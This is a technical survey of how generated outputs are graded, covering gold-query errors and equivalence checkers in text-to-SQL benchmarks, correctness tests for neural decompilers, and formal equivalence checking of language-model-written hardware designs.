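The annotator seems to have read the gold condition as "neither `-` nor `+-`". SQL instead treats `'+-'` as a separate condition, which SQLite, the test database system, converts to false. The condition therefore reduces to `rnp != '-'`, which includes patients with `+-`. Both queries return a birth date of 28 August 1989 on the test database. SpotIt found a database whose only patient has the value `+-`, where the gold query returns that patient's birth date and the candidate returns nothing. All ten methods had passed the test on this question, but all disagreed with the gold query. The correct condition is `rnp != '-' AND rnp != '+-'`. Using `OR` there would be worse than the original error, because every value differs from at least one of the two strings.

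The other question is how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997, were then diagnosed with Behcet disease and did not stay in the hospital. The gold query uses `COUNT(id)` and the candidate uses `COUNT(DISTINCT id)`. Both return 2 on the test database, but if one patient had two examinations, the gold query would count him twice. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous because the gold query could be used to measure the hospital's workload. The words "how many male patients" favor the candidate, though. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, treat several such missing `DISTINCT`s as errors in the gold query. Reported error rates therefore depend partly on how each team distinguishes a wrong answer from an ambiguous question.

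To see how often each cause occurs, Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the CSC-SQL (32B) answers that SpotIt had rejected. The candidate was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%, which leaves the gold query at fault in 64%. On 36 questions, the answers from all ten methods had passed the test but SpotIt had rejected every one. The gold query was at fault in 31 of these questions, the question was ambiguous in three, and the candidates were wrong in only two. When every method's answer disagrees with the gold query, that is therefore a good reason for a person to check the gold query.

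### Errors in the gold queries

Jin and Zhu audited BIRD Mini-Dev, a 498-question selection from BIRD, and 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer and more complex queries. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model tested each example against its database, and people with SQL expertise judged every case it flagged. They then looked for the same mistakes in other examples. An example can have several faults.

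| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not follow the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| It misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| It relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one fault | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

In one Spider example, the annotator passed latitude before longitude to a function that expects longitude first. In BIRD, a gold query about grades 1 to 12 uses enrollment from kindergarten to grade 12. Another gold query finds the slowest lap by sorting times stored as text, which puts 11:00 before 2:05. The test database had no lap of ten minutes or more, so a correct query gave the same result. Jin and Zhu added such a lap to make the results differ.

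An earlier audit by the company Arcwise found errors in 161 of the BIRD examples, or 32.3%. Both of Jin and Zhu's rates include ambiguous questions, so they overstate the share of gold queries that are plainly wrong. The Spider rate covers only examples with public gold queries and uses the August 2025 versions of those queries, which the maintainers updated that October.

Jin and Zhu next corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 text-to-SQL agents. They changed 48 examples, including 41 gold queries. Twelve agents then scored higher and four lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Agents moved five places on average. Rankings on the corrected questions correlated only weakly with those on the originals (0.32, where 1 means the same order). With 100 questions, each answer changes an agent's score by one percentage point, so chance may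 account for some of the movement.

Stricter comparison and better gold queries can move a method's score in opposite directions. CHESS ranked ninth of ten under SpotIt, which measured agreement with the uncorrected gold queries. The two studies used different samples, but the gap between their results suggests fixing the gold queries before making the comparison stricter. Otherwise, the stricter comparison will raise methods that copy an annotator's habits relative to methods that answer the question.

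### Queries the checkers cannot handle

SpotIt could encode 94–97% of the BIRD pairs. On the 135 Spider 2.0 questions that run on SQLite, it could encode only 60.9% of the pairs for the model OmniSQL and 50.9% for GPT-5. About half of the unsupported queries contain a *window function*, which computes a value for each row from a group of related rows, such as a hero's rank by height. SpotIt also cannot encode recursive queries, and it handles sorting combined with `LIMIT` imprecisely.

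Each database system has its own dialect of SQL, which widens the gap. An and Rigger ran VeriEQL, SpotIt and a related tool on 26,665 query pairs in four dialects. The tools failed on at least 44% of the pairs written for PostgreSQL and at least 95% of those for SQL Server, counting timeouts after 60 seconds as failures.

A checker can also be wrong about queries it accepts, because the same expression has different results in different systems. For employees aged 20 and 21, two ways of computing the average give:

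| System | `AVG(age)` | `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite and PostgreSQL | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

VeriEQL classifies the two queries as equivalent in every database system. An and Rigger also found that it accepts `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent, which is wrong in any system. They recommend that checkers report "unknown" instead of silently assuming that queries match.

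Ties often cause false alarms. Suppose a query sorts departments by size and keeps the first with `LIMIT 1`. If two departments tie for largest, the system may return either, so two equivalent queries can return different departments. A gold query like this allows several answers, so a fair test checks whether the candidate's answer is one of them.

### More databases, more gold queries or a judge

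Running both queries on many generated databases avoids most of the encoding problems, because the real database system executes them. An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, takes the constants from both queries and adds their neighbors, along with 0, 1 and the missing value NULL. For `id > 1` and `id > 2`, it would choose among 0, 1, 2, 3 and NULL, so it would soon try 2, which satisfies only the first condition. It tracks which conditions have come out true, false or unknown and stops after 19 databases in a row produce no new outcome. It handled every pair, taking 0.12 seconds on average. On BIRD and Spider, it found more than 91% of the differences that the two best rival tools found, plus 119 that neither found.

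SQLWitness still misses differences that depend on values outside its pool. For example, sorting by longitude and sorting by its absolute value differ only if some longitudes are negative, and the pool contained no negative numbers. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a search that starts from real data, repeats rows under new keys, changes values to match the limits in the queries, and keeps only databases that follow the schema's rules. Changing the data can also change how systems rank, as *SynSQL* (2026) reports for ten systems on BIRD and two versions of Spider.

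Testing on more databases doesn't help when a question has several reasonable readings. "What is the first name of the oldest person?" could mean one name or, if several people share the highest age, all of them. Renggli and colleagues suggest storing several gold queries and accepting a match with any of them. A candidate still fails if its reasonable reading isn't among them, and each added gold query may be wrong and let a bad candidate pass. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) instead has an organization approve one executable definition for each business measure, which settles the reading before anyone writes a query.

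A language model can also act as judge. Zeng and colleagues have one decide whether two queries are "weakly" equivalent, meaning that they would most likely return the same results on the data a business actually has. They argue that rejecting a useful query can hurt a business more than accepting one with a small flaw. They run the judge several times because its answers vary. *Expert-level False-Less EXecution Metric for Reliable Text-to-SQL Benchmark* proposes its own judge and reports that earlier ones did worse than execution accuracy, partly because they lacked context and relied on faulty gold queries.

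*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) measured both kinds of error for a judge that generates a small hypothetical database on which the queries might return different results. The test queries ran on two database systems and contained conditions that a language model evaluates. The judge rejected every wrong query, including one that lacked `DISTINCT` but had passed on execution accuracy. But it accepted only 68.0% of the correct queries on one system and 66.7% on the other.

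*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes a judge that compares the query with the question and uses no gold query, so a faulty gold query cannot affect its score. The judge is not given the schema and is instructed to assume that every table and column in the query exists. It can therefore give a high score to a query that refers to a column the database lacks.

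## Grading decompiled code

A text-to-SQL benchmark relies on its gold query answering the question correctly. In decompilation, the reference defines the task, because it is the program people already run.

A *binary* is a program in the form a processor executes, and a *decompiler* turns it back into human-readable source code. People decompile programs to analyze malware, look for vulnerabilities or maintain software whose source they lack. Compilation discards information, including variable types, function boundaries and control structures, according to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026). Many different source programs can compile to the same binary, and in real use nobody has the original source to compare with. The recovered source is therefore correct if, once compiled, it behaves as the binary does.

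Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays follow fixed rules. They leave whatever they cannot work out in plain sight, with placeholder types such as `undefined4` and generated names such as `iVar1`. Language models write cleaner C, either directly from assembly code or by rewriting a traditional decompiler's output. Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, show both kinds of output for a function that splits a number into two factors. Ghidra's version, with its loop written more compactly, is:

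```c
void FUN_00101140(int *param_1, int param_2) {
  int iVar1, iVar2;
  for (iVar2 = 1; iVar2 != param_2; iVar2++) {
    iVar1 = param_2 / iVar2;
    if (iVar2 >= iVar1 && param_2 == iVar2 * iVar1) goto LAB_0010116e;
  }
  iVar1 = 1;
LAB_0010116e:
  *param_1 = iVar2;  param_1[1] = iVar1;
}
```

The model from *LLM4Decompile* (2024), which its developers trained for decompilation, produces:

```c
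void SplitBij(int *r, int n) {
  int i, j;
  for (i = 1; i != n; i++) {
    j = n / i;
    if (i >= j) break;
  }
  r[0] = i;  r[1] = n / i;
}
```

The second version is much easier to read, but it never checks that i divides n:

| n | Binary and Ghidra | LLM4Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 16 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 10 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 7 | 7, 1 | 3, 2 |

### From recompiling to identical bytes

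Graders use five criteria, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| The candidate | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles again | The code is valid | Anything it computes |
| Passes the given tests (*re-executability*) | Same results on a few fixed inputs | Any other input |
| Agrees on fuzzed inputs | Same results on many inputs grown from the reference | Inputs the fuzzer did not reach |
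| Shows no difference in a bounded symbolic comparison | Same results on every input within the bounds | Longer runs, larger buffers, unmodeled library calls |
| Compiles to the same bytes | Same machine code | Functions and data outside the compared code |

Compiling is weak evidence that decompiled code is correct. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026) gave a model only the argument and return types of functions in Dart, a language for mobile apps, and none of their machine code. The model had ten attempts at each function. In one run, at least one attempt compiled for all 174 tasks, but the model solved only five. In the other run, at least one attempt compiled for 173 tasks, and the model solved three.

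Decompiled code can fail to compile even when its logic is correct. Shypula and colleagues wrote an exporter that adds missing declarations to Ghidra's output. On optimized functions, it raised the share that compiled from 39.5% to 92.8% and the share that passed the tests from 34.2% to 80.3%, so much of Ghidra's code had been correct except for the missing declarations.

### Where the given tests fall short

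*LLM4Decompile* used re-executability as its headline measure, and it has become the usual one. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, give an example from ExeBench, a collection of C functions with tests. The function converts an index into coordinates on a grid stored in bands six columns wide, with a narrower last band. Its main lines are:

```c
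long D = 6, col = v / (height * 6), maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;
if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; D = width - maxcol * 6; }
long w = v - col * height * 6;
*x = col * 6 + w % D;
*y = height - 1 - w / D;
```

SK2Decompile, a model that rewrites Hex-Rays output, merged the constant 6 and the band width D into one variable. With the names changed to match, its version is:

```c
long r = 6, col = v / (height * r), maxcol = (width - 4) / r;
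if (col >= maxcol) { col = maxcol; r = width - maxcol * r; }
long w = v - col * height * r;
*x = col * r + w % r;
*y = height - 1 - w / r;
```

For v = 100, width = 16 and height = 8, both programs place the index in the last band, which is four columns wide. The original then computes w = 100 − 2·8·6 = 4 and returns (12, 6). The rewrite has already changed r to 4, so it computes w = 100 − 2·8·4 = 36 and returns (8, −2), which is off the grid. None of the ten tests that come with the function reaches the last band, so the rewrite passes them all.

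Liu and colleagues built a checker, Decompile-Diverge, to find such cases:

1. It writes a driver for each function, a small program that turns raw bytes into arguments of the right types.
2. A fuzzer runs the original function for up to ten minutes and keeps a set of inputs.
3. The checker compiles the decompiled code and runs it on the same inputs.
4. It compares the return value, the bytes the function wrote and the program's global variables. A separate build with AddressSanitizer detects crashes.

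The comparison masks pointers because addresses can differ between builds. It also leaves out the heap and the stack. For functions without existing tests, a difference counts only if it appears again in four reruns.

The team found that 4.9% of the 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on the fuzzed inputs. In 77% of those, the output changed without a crash. Fuzzing also missed faults in 1.2% of all the functions that went through both checks, which failed a supplied test but matched on every fuzzed input. Running both checks is therefore safer than relying on either one alone.

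### Cleaner code that changes behavior

The team also collected 291 C functions from open-source libraries and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. DeGPT-Qwen in this table lightly edits Ghidra's output, and GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose language model. Percentages are out of all functions in each set.

| System | Library functions: compile | Match | Vulnerable functions: compile | Match | Lose the known crash |
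|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| DeGPT-Qwen, rewriting Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 4% |

On the library functions, LLM4Decompile produced more code that compiles, but Ghidra produced more that matches. Of the 291 functions, both matched on 137, only Ghidra on 77, and only LLM4Decompile on 42. Running both and keeping whichever version matched would therefore cover 256 functions, or 88%.

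Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to details that the models made up. For example, Hex-Rays might output `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes at offset 40 from the address in `a1`. To turn this into `conn->timeout`, a model has to invent a record type with a `timeout` field. If that field isn't at offset 40, the new program reads the wrong memory.

Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those with an introduced field, type or called function diverged, compared with 20% of the rest. Most of the introduced names were new labels for something real, but about 12% were fabrications. Difficult functions may lead to both more invention and more errors, so these figures don't prove that the inventions cause the divergence. But DeGPT-Qwen, which removed only 16% of the placeholders, stayed close to Ghidra on every measure.

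### Keeping the vulnerabilities

An analyst who decompiles a program to look for security holes needs the decompiled code to preserve them, whereas the owner of a program being translated to Rust is usually glad to lose a memory error. This requirement is stronger than refinement of the original C source. An out-of-bounds write is undefined behavior in C, so refinement would accept any behavior from the candidate on an input that triggers one. If the binary is the reference, the candidate has to reproduce the fault.

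To test this, Liu and colleagues ran the recompiled functions on inputs that crash the originals. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of the 287 vulnerable functions, and 25 of those no longer crashed. An analyst who fuzzed those 25 would conclude that the flaw was absent. Ghidra's output compiled far less often, but every function that did compile still crashed.

Traditional decompilers can also lose flaws. *Deep-Learning-based Vulnerability Detection in Binary Executables* (2022) reports that RetDec, which optimizes the code it recovers, simplified some test programs so much that the planted flaw was gone.

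Clean decompiled code can also make it easier to find flaws carried over from the original program. Shypula and colleagues took small programs in which CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for dangerous patterns, had found the planted flaws. They compiled the programs, decompiled them and ran CodeQL again. It found 17.6% of the flaws in code decompiled by their model, Decaf, and 0.8% in code decompiled by Ghidra. They suspect that CodeQL's queries depend partly on declarations of library functions, which Decaf had learned to supply.

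### Searching for differences with a solver

Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, start from a bounds check like this one, on unsigned 32-bit numbers:

```c
return offset <= capacity && length <= capacity - offset;   /* binary */
return offset + length <= capacity;                         /* candidate */
```

With a capacity of 64, an offset of 1 and a length of 4,294,967,295, the sum of the offset and length wraps to 0, so the candidate accepts a request that the original rejects. Uniformly random offsets and lengths would expose the difference about once in 66 million tries, but a solver can find it directly from the two formulas.

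The SymDec system symbolically executes the original and recompiled binaries separately. For each pair of paths, it uses a solver to search for an input that follows both paths and gives different outputs. It then runs both binaries on any input it finds, so an error in the symbolic model cannot produce a false report. If the outputs differ, a language model receives the input and both outputs and revises the source code.

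The team tested 120 functions, each compiled for two processor types at four optimization levels, which gave 960 tasks. SymDec found a difference in 4.5% of the first candidates to pass all ten supplied tests, and a fuzzer with a similar time budget found one in 2.4%.

The feedback also improved repairs. The model made one revision to each candidate that had failed at least one test. Of the revised programs, 93.3% passed all ten tests with symbolic feedback, 90.7% with fuzzing feedback and 90.1% with only the failing tests. These gains are small relative to the variation between repetitions, which was about two points for symbolic feedback. But a separate check for remaining faults, in which a language model proposed inputs and the team ran them, gave the same ranking. It confirmed differences in 6.3% of the programs repaired with symbolic feedback, 9.3% with fuzzing and 11.3% with the tests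 alone.

After full repair, 97.2% of the tasks had a candidate that passed the tests, but only 56.5% also completed the symbolic comparison with no difference found. For most of the others, the comparison timed out or covered only some of the paths. Even a completed comparison covers only buffers up to a set size. SymDec does not model files, global state or several threads running at once, so functions that depend on them need further work.

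### Identical bytes

If a candidate compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original, the two binaries behave alike on every input, so the grader needs no tests or solver. *Echo* (2026) calls this goal *matching decompilation*. Fans of classic video games have long pursued it to reconstruct lost source code.

Decompiled code can be correct without recompiling to identical bytes, because the same computation can have many machine-code forms. Byte identity also requires the original compiler and settings. Shypula and colleagues compiled their test functions with GCC. When they recompiled the candidates with Clang instead, none matched byte for byte, although 70.5% of the chosen candidates for optimized functions still passed the tests.

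With the right compiler, byte identity becomes a good way to search. Decaf has a model write 32 candidates for each function and compiles them all. If one matches the binary, Decaf returns it. Otherwise, a second model picks the candidate whose machine code looks most likely to be equivalent. These are the results on optimized functions without their original names:

| | One candidate | Best of 32, as Decaf chose it |
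|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | 38.0% | 70.9% |
| Passes the tests | 59.1% | 83.9% |

At least 13% of the functions passed the tests without matching the bytes. Some of these are probably correct, and others may be wrong in ways the tests miss.

Nearly matching bytes are much weaker evidence. For the factor function above, one correct candidate and one wrong candidate were equally far from the original in bytes.

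The match in the table could also accept a candidate that calls the wrong helper function. A compiler leaves the addresses of other functions and global variables blank for a later step to fill in, and Decaf treats those bytes as wildcards. A grader can catch this error by checking that each blank refers to the same function or variable in both programs.

### What the binary does not record

Machine code does not label the values in registers and memory with C types. A *calling convention* fixes which registers or stack positions hold a function's arguments, but a checker needs the number and types of the arguments to apply it. Hu and colleagues supply this information with each task. In real use, an analyst or a tool must infer it, and a wrong guess makes the checker test the wrong inputs.

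Decompiled code can compile to a byte-identical binary and still have the wrong types, because a record of two integers and an array of two integers can produce the same machine code. In Decaf's correct version of the factor function, the array becomes an `image_t` record with the fields `cols` and `rows`. This version computes the right numbers, but nothing in the binary suggests that they describe an image.

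The compiler may also have used undefined behavior in the source to remove code, such as the overflow test `x + 1 > x` described earlier. The decompiled program should then lack that code too, because the binary does. A benchmark that builds its reference from the source without optimization could wrongly reject that program, so it is safer to use the binary that the decompiler read as the reference, as SymDec does.

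*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) accounts for code lost in compilation when it rates the difficulty of its test functions. For example, if the compiler computes a loop's result in advance, the loop disappears from the binary and poses little challenge to a decompiler.

A candidate can also add undefined behavior that the binary never had. On the grid function, LLM4Decompile replaced the test `v / (height * 6) >= maxcol` with `v >= maxcol * height * 6`. With a width of 10¹⁰ and a height of 10⁹, the product overflows a signed 64-bit number, although the original computes nothing that large. Such faults can remain in the source even when the bytes match, because a match shows only that one compiler produced the right code, and another compiler could treat the overflow differently.

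### Answers in the prompt

Abualazm and colleagues discovered that the software in their earlier experiments had copied up to ten lines of each task's tests into the model's prompt, then used the same tests for grading. This affected all 154 tasks, and for 133 of them the prompt contained the whole test suite. When a prompt was too long, the software cut the assembly code first and kept the tests. The team discarded the affected results.

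If a prompt contains a function's original name and parameter names, a model may also write the function from memory without using the machine code. Abualazm and colleagues replaced these names and related hints with neutral ones, keeping the types and instructions. The number of tasks solved fell from 42 to 7, while the share of attempts that compiled rose from 77% to 85%. The pretrained base model, with no further training for this task, solved 36 when given only the original names and types.

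A benchmark of how well a model reads machine code should remove symbol names, because a model that recognizes a name may write the function from memory. Checking candidates on fuzzed inputs does not detect this, since a correct function passes either way. An analyst who has names should still use them.

### Readable and correct

Readers of decompiled code want to understand it, so a grader has to consider clarity as well as behavior. Abualazm and colleagues cite DecompileBench, a benchmark of 23,400 functions, on which language-model decompilers scored higher than commercial tools for understandability but 52.2% lower for functional correctness. A language model judged understandability, and it may have rewarded the same confident-sounding names that mislead human readers.

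Correct behavior and readability don't always conflict. When Decaf chose among 32 candidates by their compiled code, its output passed more tests and was also closer to the wording of the original source. A grader can therefore check behavior first and rank only the passing candidates by clarity. If no readable candidate passes, it is better to give the analyst the traditional decompiler's version, because its placeholders show which parts are uncertain.

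## Grading hardware designs

Engineers usually design digital chips at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), in a hardware description language such as Verilog. RTL code describes the registers that store a circuit's bits and the logic that computes their next values at each clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, and other tools arrange the gates on the chip. Each step should preserve the circuit's behavior, because a fault that reaches the factory may force the company to make the chip again.

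Chip designers routinely check equivalence. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026), they compare one version of the RTL with another, the RTL with the gates, and a design before and after a late change. In each case, the earlier version defines what is wanted. But when a language model writes RTL from an English description, the stored design, which engineers call the *golden* design, is only a reference solution.

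### Joining two circuits

A circuit is *combinational* if its outputs depend only on its current inputs. To compare two such circuits, a checker feeds both circuits the same inputs and adds gates that produce a single output d, which is 1 whenever any pair of corresponding outputs differs. Engineers call the combined circuit a *miter*. The checker then uses a solver to search for an input that makes d equal to 1.

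Suppose the reference outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here is the reference with a correct and a wrong candidate:

```verilog
assign y = a ^ b;                // reference: exclusive or
assign y = (a | b) & ~(a & b);   // correct candidate
assign y = a | b;                // wrong candidate
```

| a | b | Reference | Correct candidate | d | Wrong candidate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
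| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the correct candidate, d is never 1, so the circuits are equivalent. For the wrong one, the solver returns a = b = 1 as a counterexample.

### Clock cycles, resets and delays

Most circuits also have registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. These two circuits both output 1 in every third cycle:

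```verilog
// reference: a two-bit counter that runs 0, 1, 2
always @(posedge clk) if (rst) count <= 0; else count <= (count == 2) ? 0 : count + 1;
assign y = (count == 2);

// candidate: a single 1 moving around three bits
always @(posedge clk) if (rst) ring <= 3'b001; else ring <= {ring[1:0], ring[2]};
assign y = ring[2];
```

| Cycles after reset | `count` | `ring` | Both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
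| 0 | 0 | 001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 010 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 001 | 0 |

If the solver could start the registers at any values, it might choose 0 for `count` and 100 for `ring` and report a difference that never occurs after a reset. A *sequential* check avoids this by induction over cycles. The base case shows that the outputs match for the first k cycles after a reset. The inductive step shows that if they match for k cycles in a row, starting from any register values, they also match in the next cycle.

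With k = 3, the step fails. If `count` starts at 3 and `ring` at 000, both outputs are 0 for three cycles, but the reference outputs 1 in the fourth, when `count` reaches 2. With k = 4, the step succeeds. If `count` starts at 3, the reference outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, which the candidate cannot match because its output repeats every three cycles. If `count` starts at any other value, both outputs repeat every three cycles, so four matching cycles ensure that the fifth matches too. A reset along the way resynchronizes the two circuits. Together with the base case, this proves that the outputs match in every cycle after a reset.

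A checker that completes only the base case has a bounded result, which covers just the first k cycles after a reset.

Designs can also differ in when a reset takes effect. A *synchronous* reset takes effect at the next clock tick, and an *asynchronous* one takes effect immediately. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated design for eight registers with an asynchronous reset that failed in 44 of 436 samples because of its reset timing.

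Delays cause trouble more often. Consider two designs that output the larger of two numbers, one directly and one through a register:

| Cycle | Inputs | Direct output | Output through a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 5 | Initial value |
| 2 | 9, 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4 | 9 |

A cycle-by-cycle check rejects two designs that produce the same results after different numbers of cycles. A *transactional* check compares each result at the cycle when it is due, so someone has to specify how many cycles each design takes.

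### Modules cut from real chips

VerilogEval, a common benchmark of 156 tasks, simulates each candidate design on fixed inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference solution. *VeriInteresting* (2026) explains that VeriThoughts instead uses Yosys, an open-source tool suite, to check whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference.

Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) found in *NotSoTiny* that the choice can change a score greatly. They collected designs from Tiny Tapeout, a program that lets many people share the cost of making a chip. For each task, they removed one module from a design and asked a model to rewrite it, given only the rest. The removed module is the golden design. Their Yosys script builds the miter, tries a combinational check and then uses induction with k = 30. They warn that the result is bounded at that depth and may miss bugs that take longer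 to appear.

The projects came with their own simulation tests, but these checked very little. Half of them contained at most one assertion, and the median test exercised about 67% of the code. Across three models, 95–97% of the modules that compiled also passed. The formal results for the four largest models were far lower:

| Model | Compiles | Proved equivalent | Average share of partitions matched |
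|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |

If 95% of Qwen3-Coder's compiling modules pass their tests, it would score about 82% in simulation, three and a half times its formal score. These are open models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

The last column shows partial credit. Yosys divides each design into partitions of logic, and a candidate that matches two of three partitions earns 67%. Ghorab and colleagues suggest that models often solve the simpler partitions and fail on the harder ones.

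The benchmark leans towards designs that are easy to check, because the team used the script to check each golden module against itself and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks that worked without adjustment.

The formal scores may also be too harsh, because the rest of a design doesn't always determine the missing module. For example, if the module blinks a light, the surrounding code may not specify how fast, and a model that picks a different speed from the reference fails.

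### A C program as the reference

Chip companies often write a C program first and treat it as the specification for an arithmetic circuit. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives such a program to a group of language-model agents and checks the resulting hardware design against it with hw-cbmc, a tool that compares C with Verilog.

A C compiler first splits the program into functions. The agents write one hardware module per function, starting with the functions that call no others, so every module they build on has already passed its check. If a check fails, an agent receives a simplified counterexample and patches the code, up to 20 times.

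The largest designs are 16-bit floating-point adders and subtractors of about 1,130 lines of Verilog. The adder's top module passed in all 20 runs, 13 of them on the first attempt. Two large modules it depends on passed in 85% and 95% of runs, so the whole adder would pass in at most 81% of runs. When the agents had to write the adder in one piece, with the same checker and about 30 rounds of repair, they never got it right.

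Counterexamples raised the success rate on one module from 55% to 95%, though these figures are rough because each setting had 20 runs. Li and colleagues report no simulation pass rates, so their results can't show how many faults simulation would have missed.

C has no clock, so the checker also needs the number of cycles after which the hardware's answer is due. An agent reads this from the written specification and puts it in the *harness*, the code that feeds both programs the same inputs and compares the outputs. Because an agent writes the harness, a person should review its assumptions about the inputs. When the specification set a number of cycles, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% for an adder in HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for AI chips, and from 100% to 80% for a multiplier.

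Equivalence also doesn't cover a design's area or speed, which hardware engineers care about after correctness. The generated HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's version and was 85% slower.

### Proofs about circuits in Lean

Xiong and colleagues have a model write circuits in CktLean, a hardware language inside Lean, from which a compiler produces SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. Lean rejects some common mistakes immediately, such as adding an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. It also allows proofs about a circuit's behavior over time. For an original design and a revised one, the theorem has the form

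∀x, ∀t, H(x, t) → orig(x, t) = revised(x, t)

Here x is the whole stream of inputs, t is the clock cycle, and H collects assumptions about the starting state and reset.

A small example from their paper is an 8-bit counter, whose value in cycle t should be t mod 256. The counter holds 0 in cycle 0. If it holds t mod 256 in cycle t, then adding 1 and wrapping at 256 gives (t + 1) mod 256 in the next cycle. By induction, its value is correct in every cycle.

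On 30 VerilogEval problems, the team compared a single attempt with a process in which Lean shows the model what remains to be proved after each step:

| | Single attempt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 77% | 100% |
| Passes simulation | 50% | 70% |
| Passes the Yosys equivalence check | 70% | 73% |
| Lean accepts the proof | 53.3% | 63.3% |

The gap between simulation and formal checking is much smaller than in NotSoTiny and in the opposite direction, with more designs passing the formal check than passing simulation. This is odd, since a design equivalent to the reference solution should pass every test that the reference passes, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain it. Some simulations may have failed for reasons unrelated to the design's behavior, as in one VerilogEval problem where the test used port names that the design lacked. The equivalence check may also have ignored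 differences just after start-up. Until the cause is known, 73% is not a reliable estimate of the share of correct designs.

For the Lean proofs, the model writes both the circuit and the specification, so if it misreads the problem, it can prove that the circuit meets the wrong specification. The proofs also cover only the CktLean version of the circuit, not the SystemVerilog that the compiler produces from it.

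The model was also less accurate when it wrote in CktLean. Across all 156 VerilogEval problems, 83.3% of its CktLean designs passed simulation, compared with 94.2% when it wrote SystemVerilog directly with the same budget.

### When a description allows several designs

Both designs in the earlier table fit the description "Output the larger of two numbers." But if the golden design is the direct one, a cycle-by-cycle check rejects the version with a register.

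Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) note in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* that a divider's description may state how the quotient and remainder relate to the inputs but omit what happens on division by zero, or in which cycles the output is valid. They generated ten designs from each of five hard descriptions in the benchmark RTLLM. Each set of ten showed four to nine different behaviors, and zero to six of the designs passed the official tests.

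The team then had a model write rules for timing and unusual inputs and added them to the descriptions. For each task, the ten designs now showed one to three different behaviors, and five to ten of them passed. After one round of repair guided by counterexamples, all ten behaved alike and passed. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from requirements missing from the descriptions. The experiment can't show how many of the rejected designs were reasonable readings of the description, and no other study here measures that.

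The golden design can also contradict its own documentation. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports several such cases. In one, the documentation of a random number generator requires it to acknowledge a request after software has read all the bits, but the golden design acknowledges it as soon as it has generated them. A candidate that followed the documentation would fail an equivalence check.

The simplest remedy is to state the golden design's reset style and number of cycles in the task description. A grader can also compare outputs only in cycles that the design marks as valid. This permits different delays, but the description must then define the valid signal.

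### Agreement between models

Often there is no golden design. In *NoTB*, Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for agreement among designs from different models. For each description, they take five designs from each of four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder. The commercial checker JasperGold compares the designs in pairs, and the system groups those that JasperGold proves equivalent. If the largest group includes designs from enough of the models, the system accepts it. Undecided comparisons never join designs, so they can reduce the number of accepted tasks but cannot create false agreement.

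They tried this on 70 tasks, using the benchmark's official tests to decide which designs were correct:

| Models in the largest group | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% |
| At least 2 | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| At least 3 | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| All 4 | 19 | 18 | 95% |

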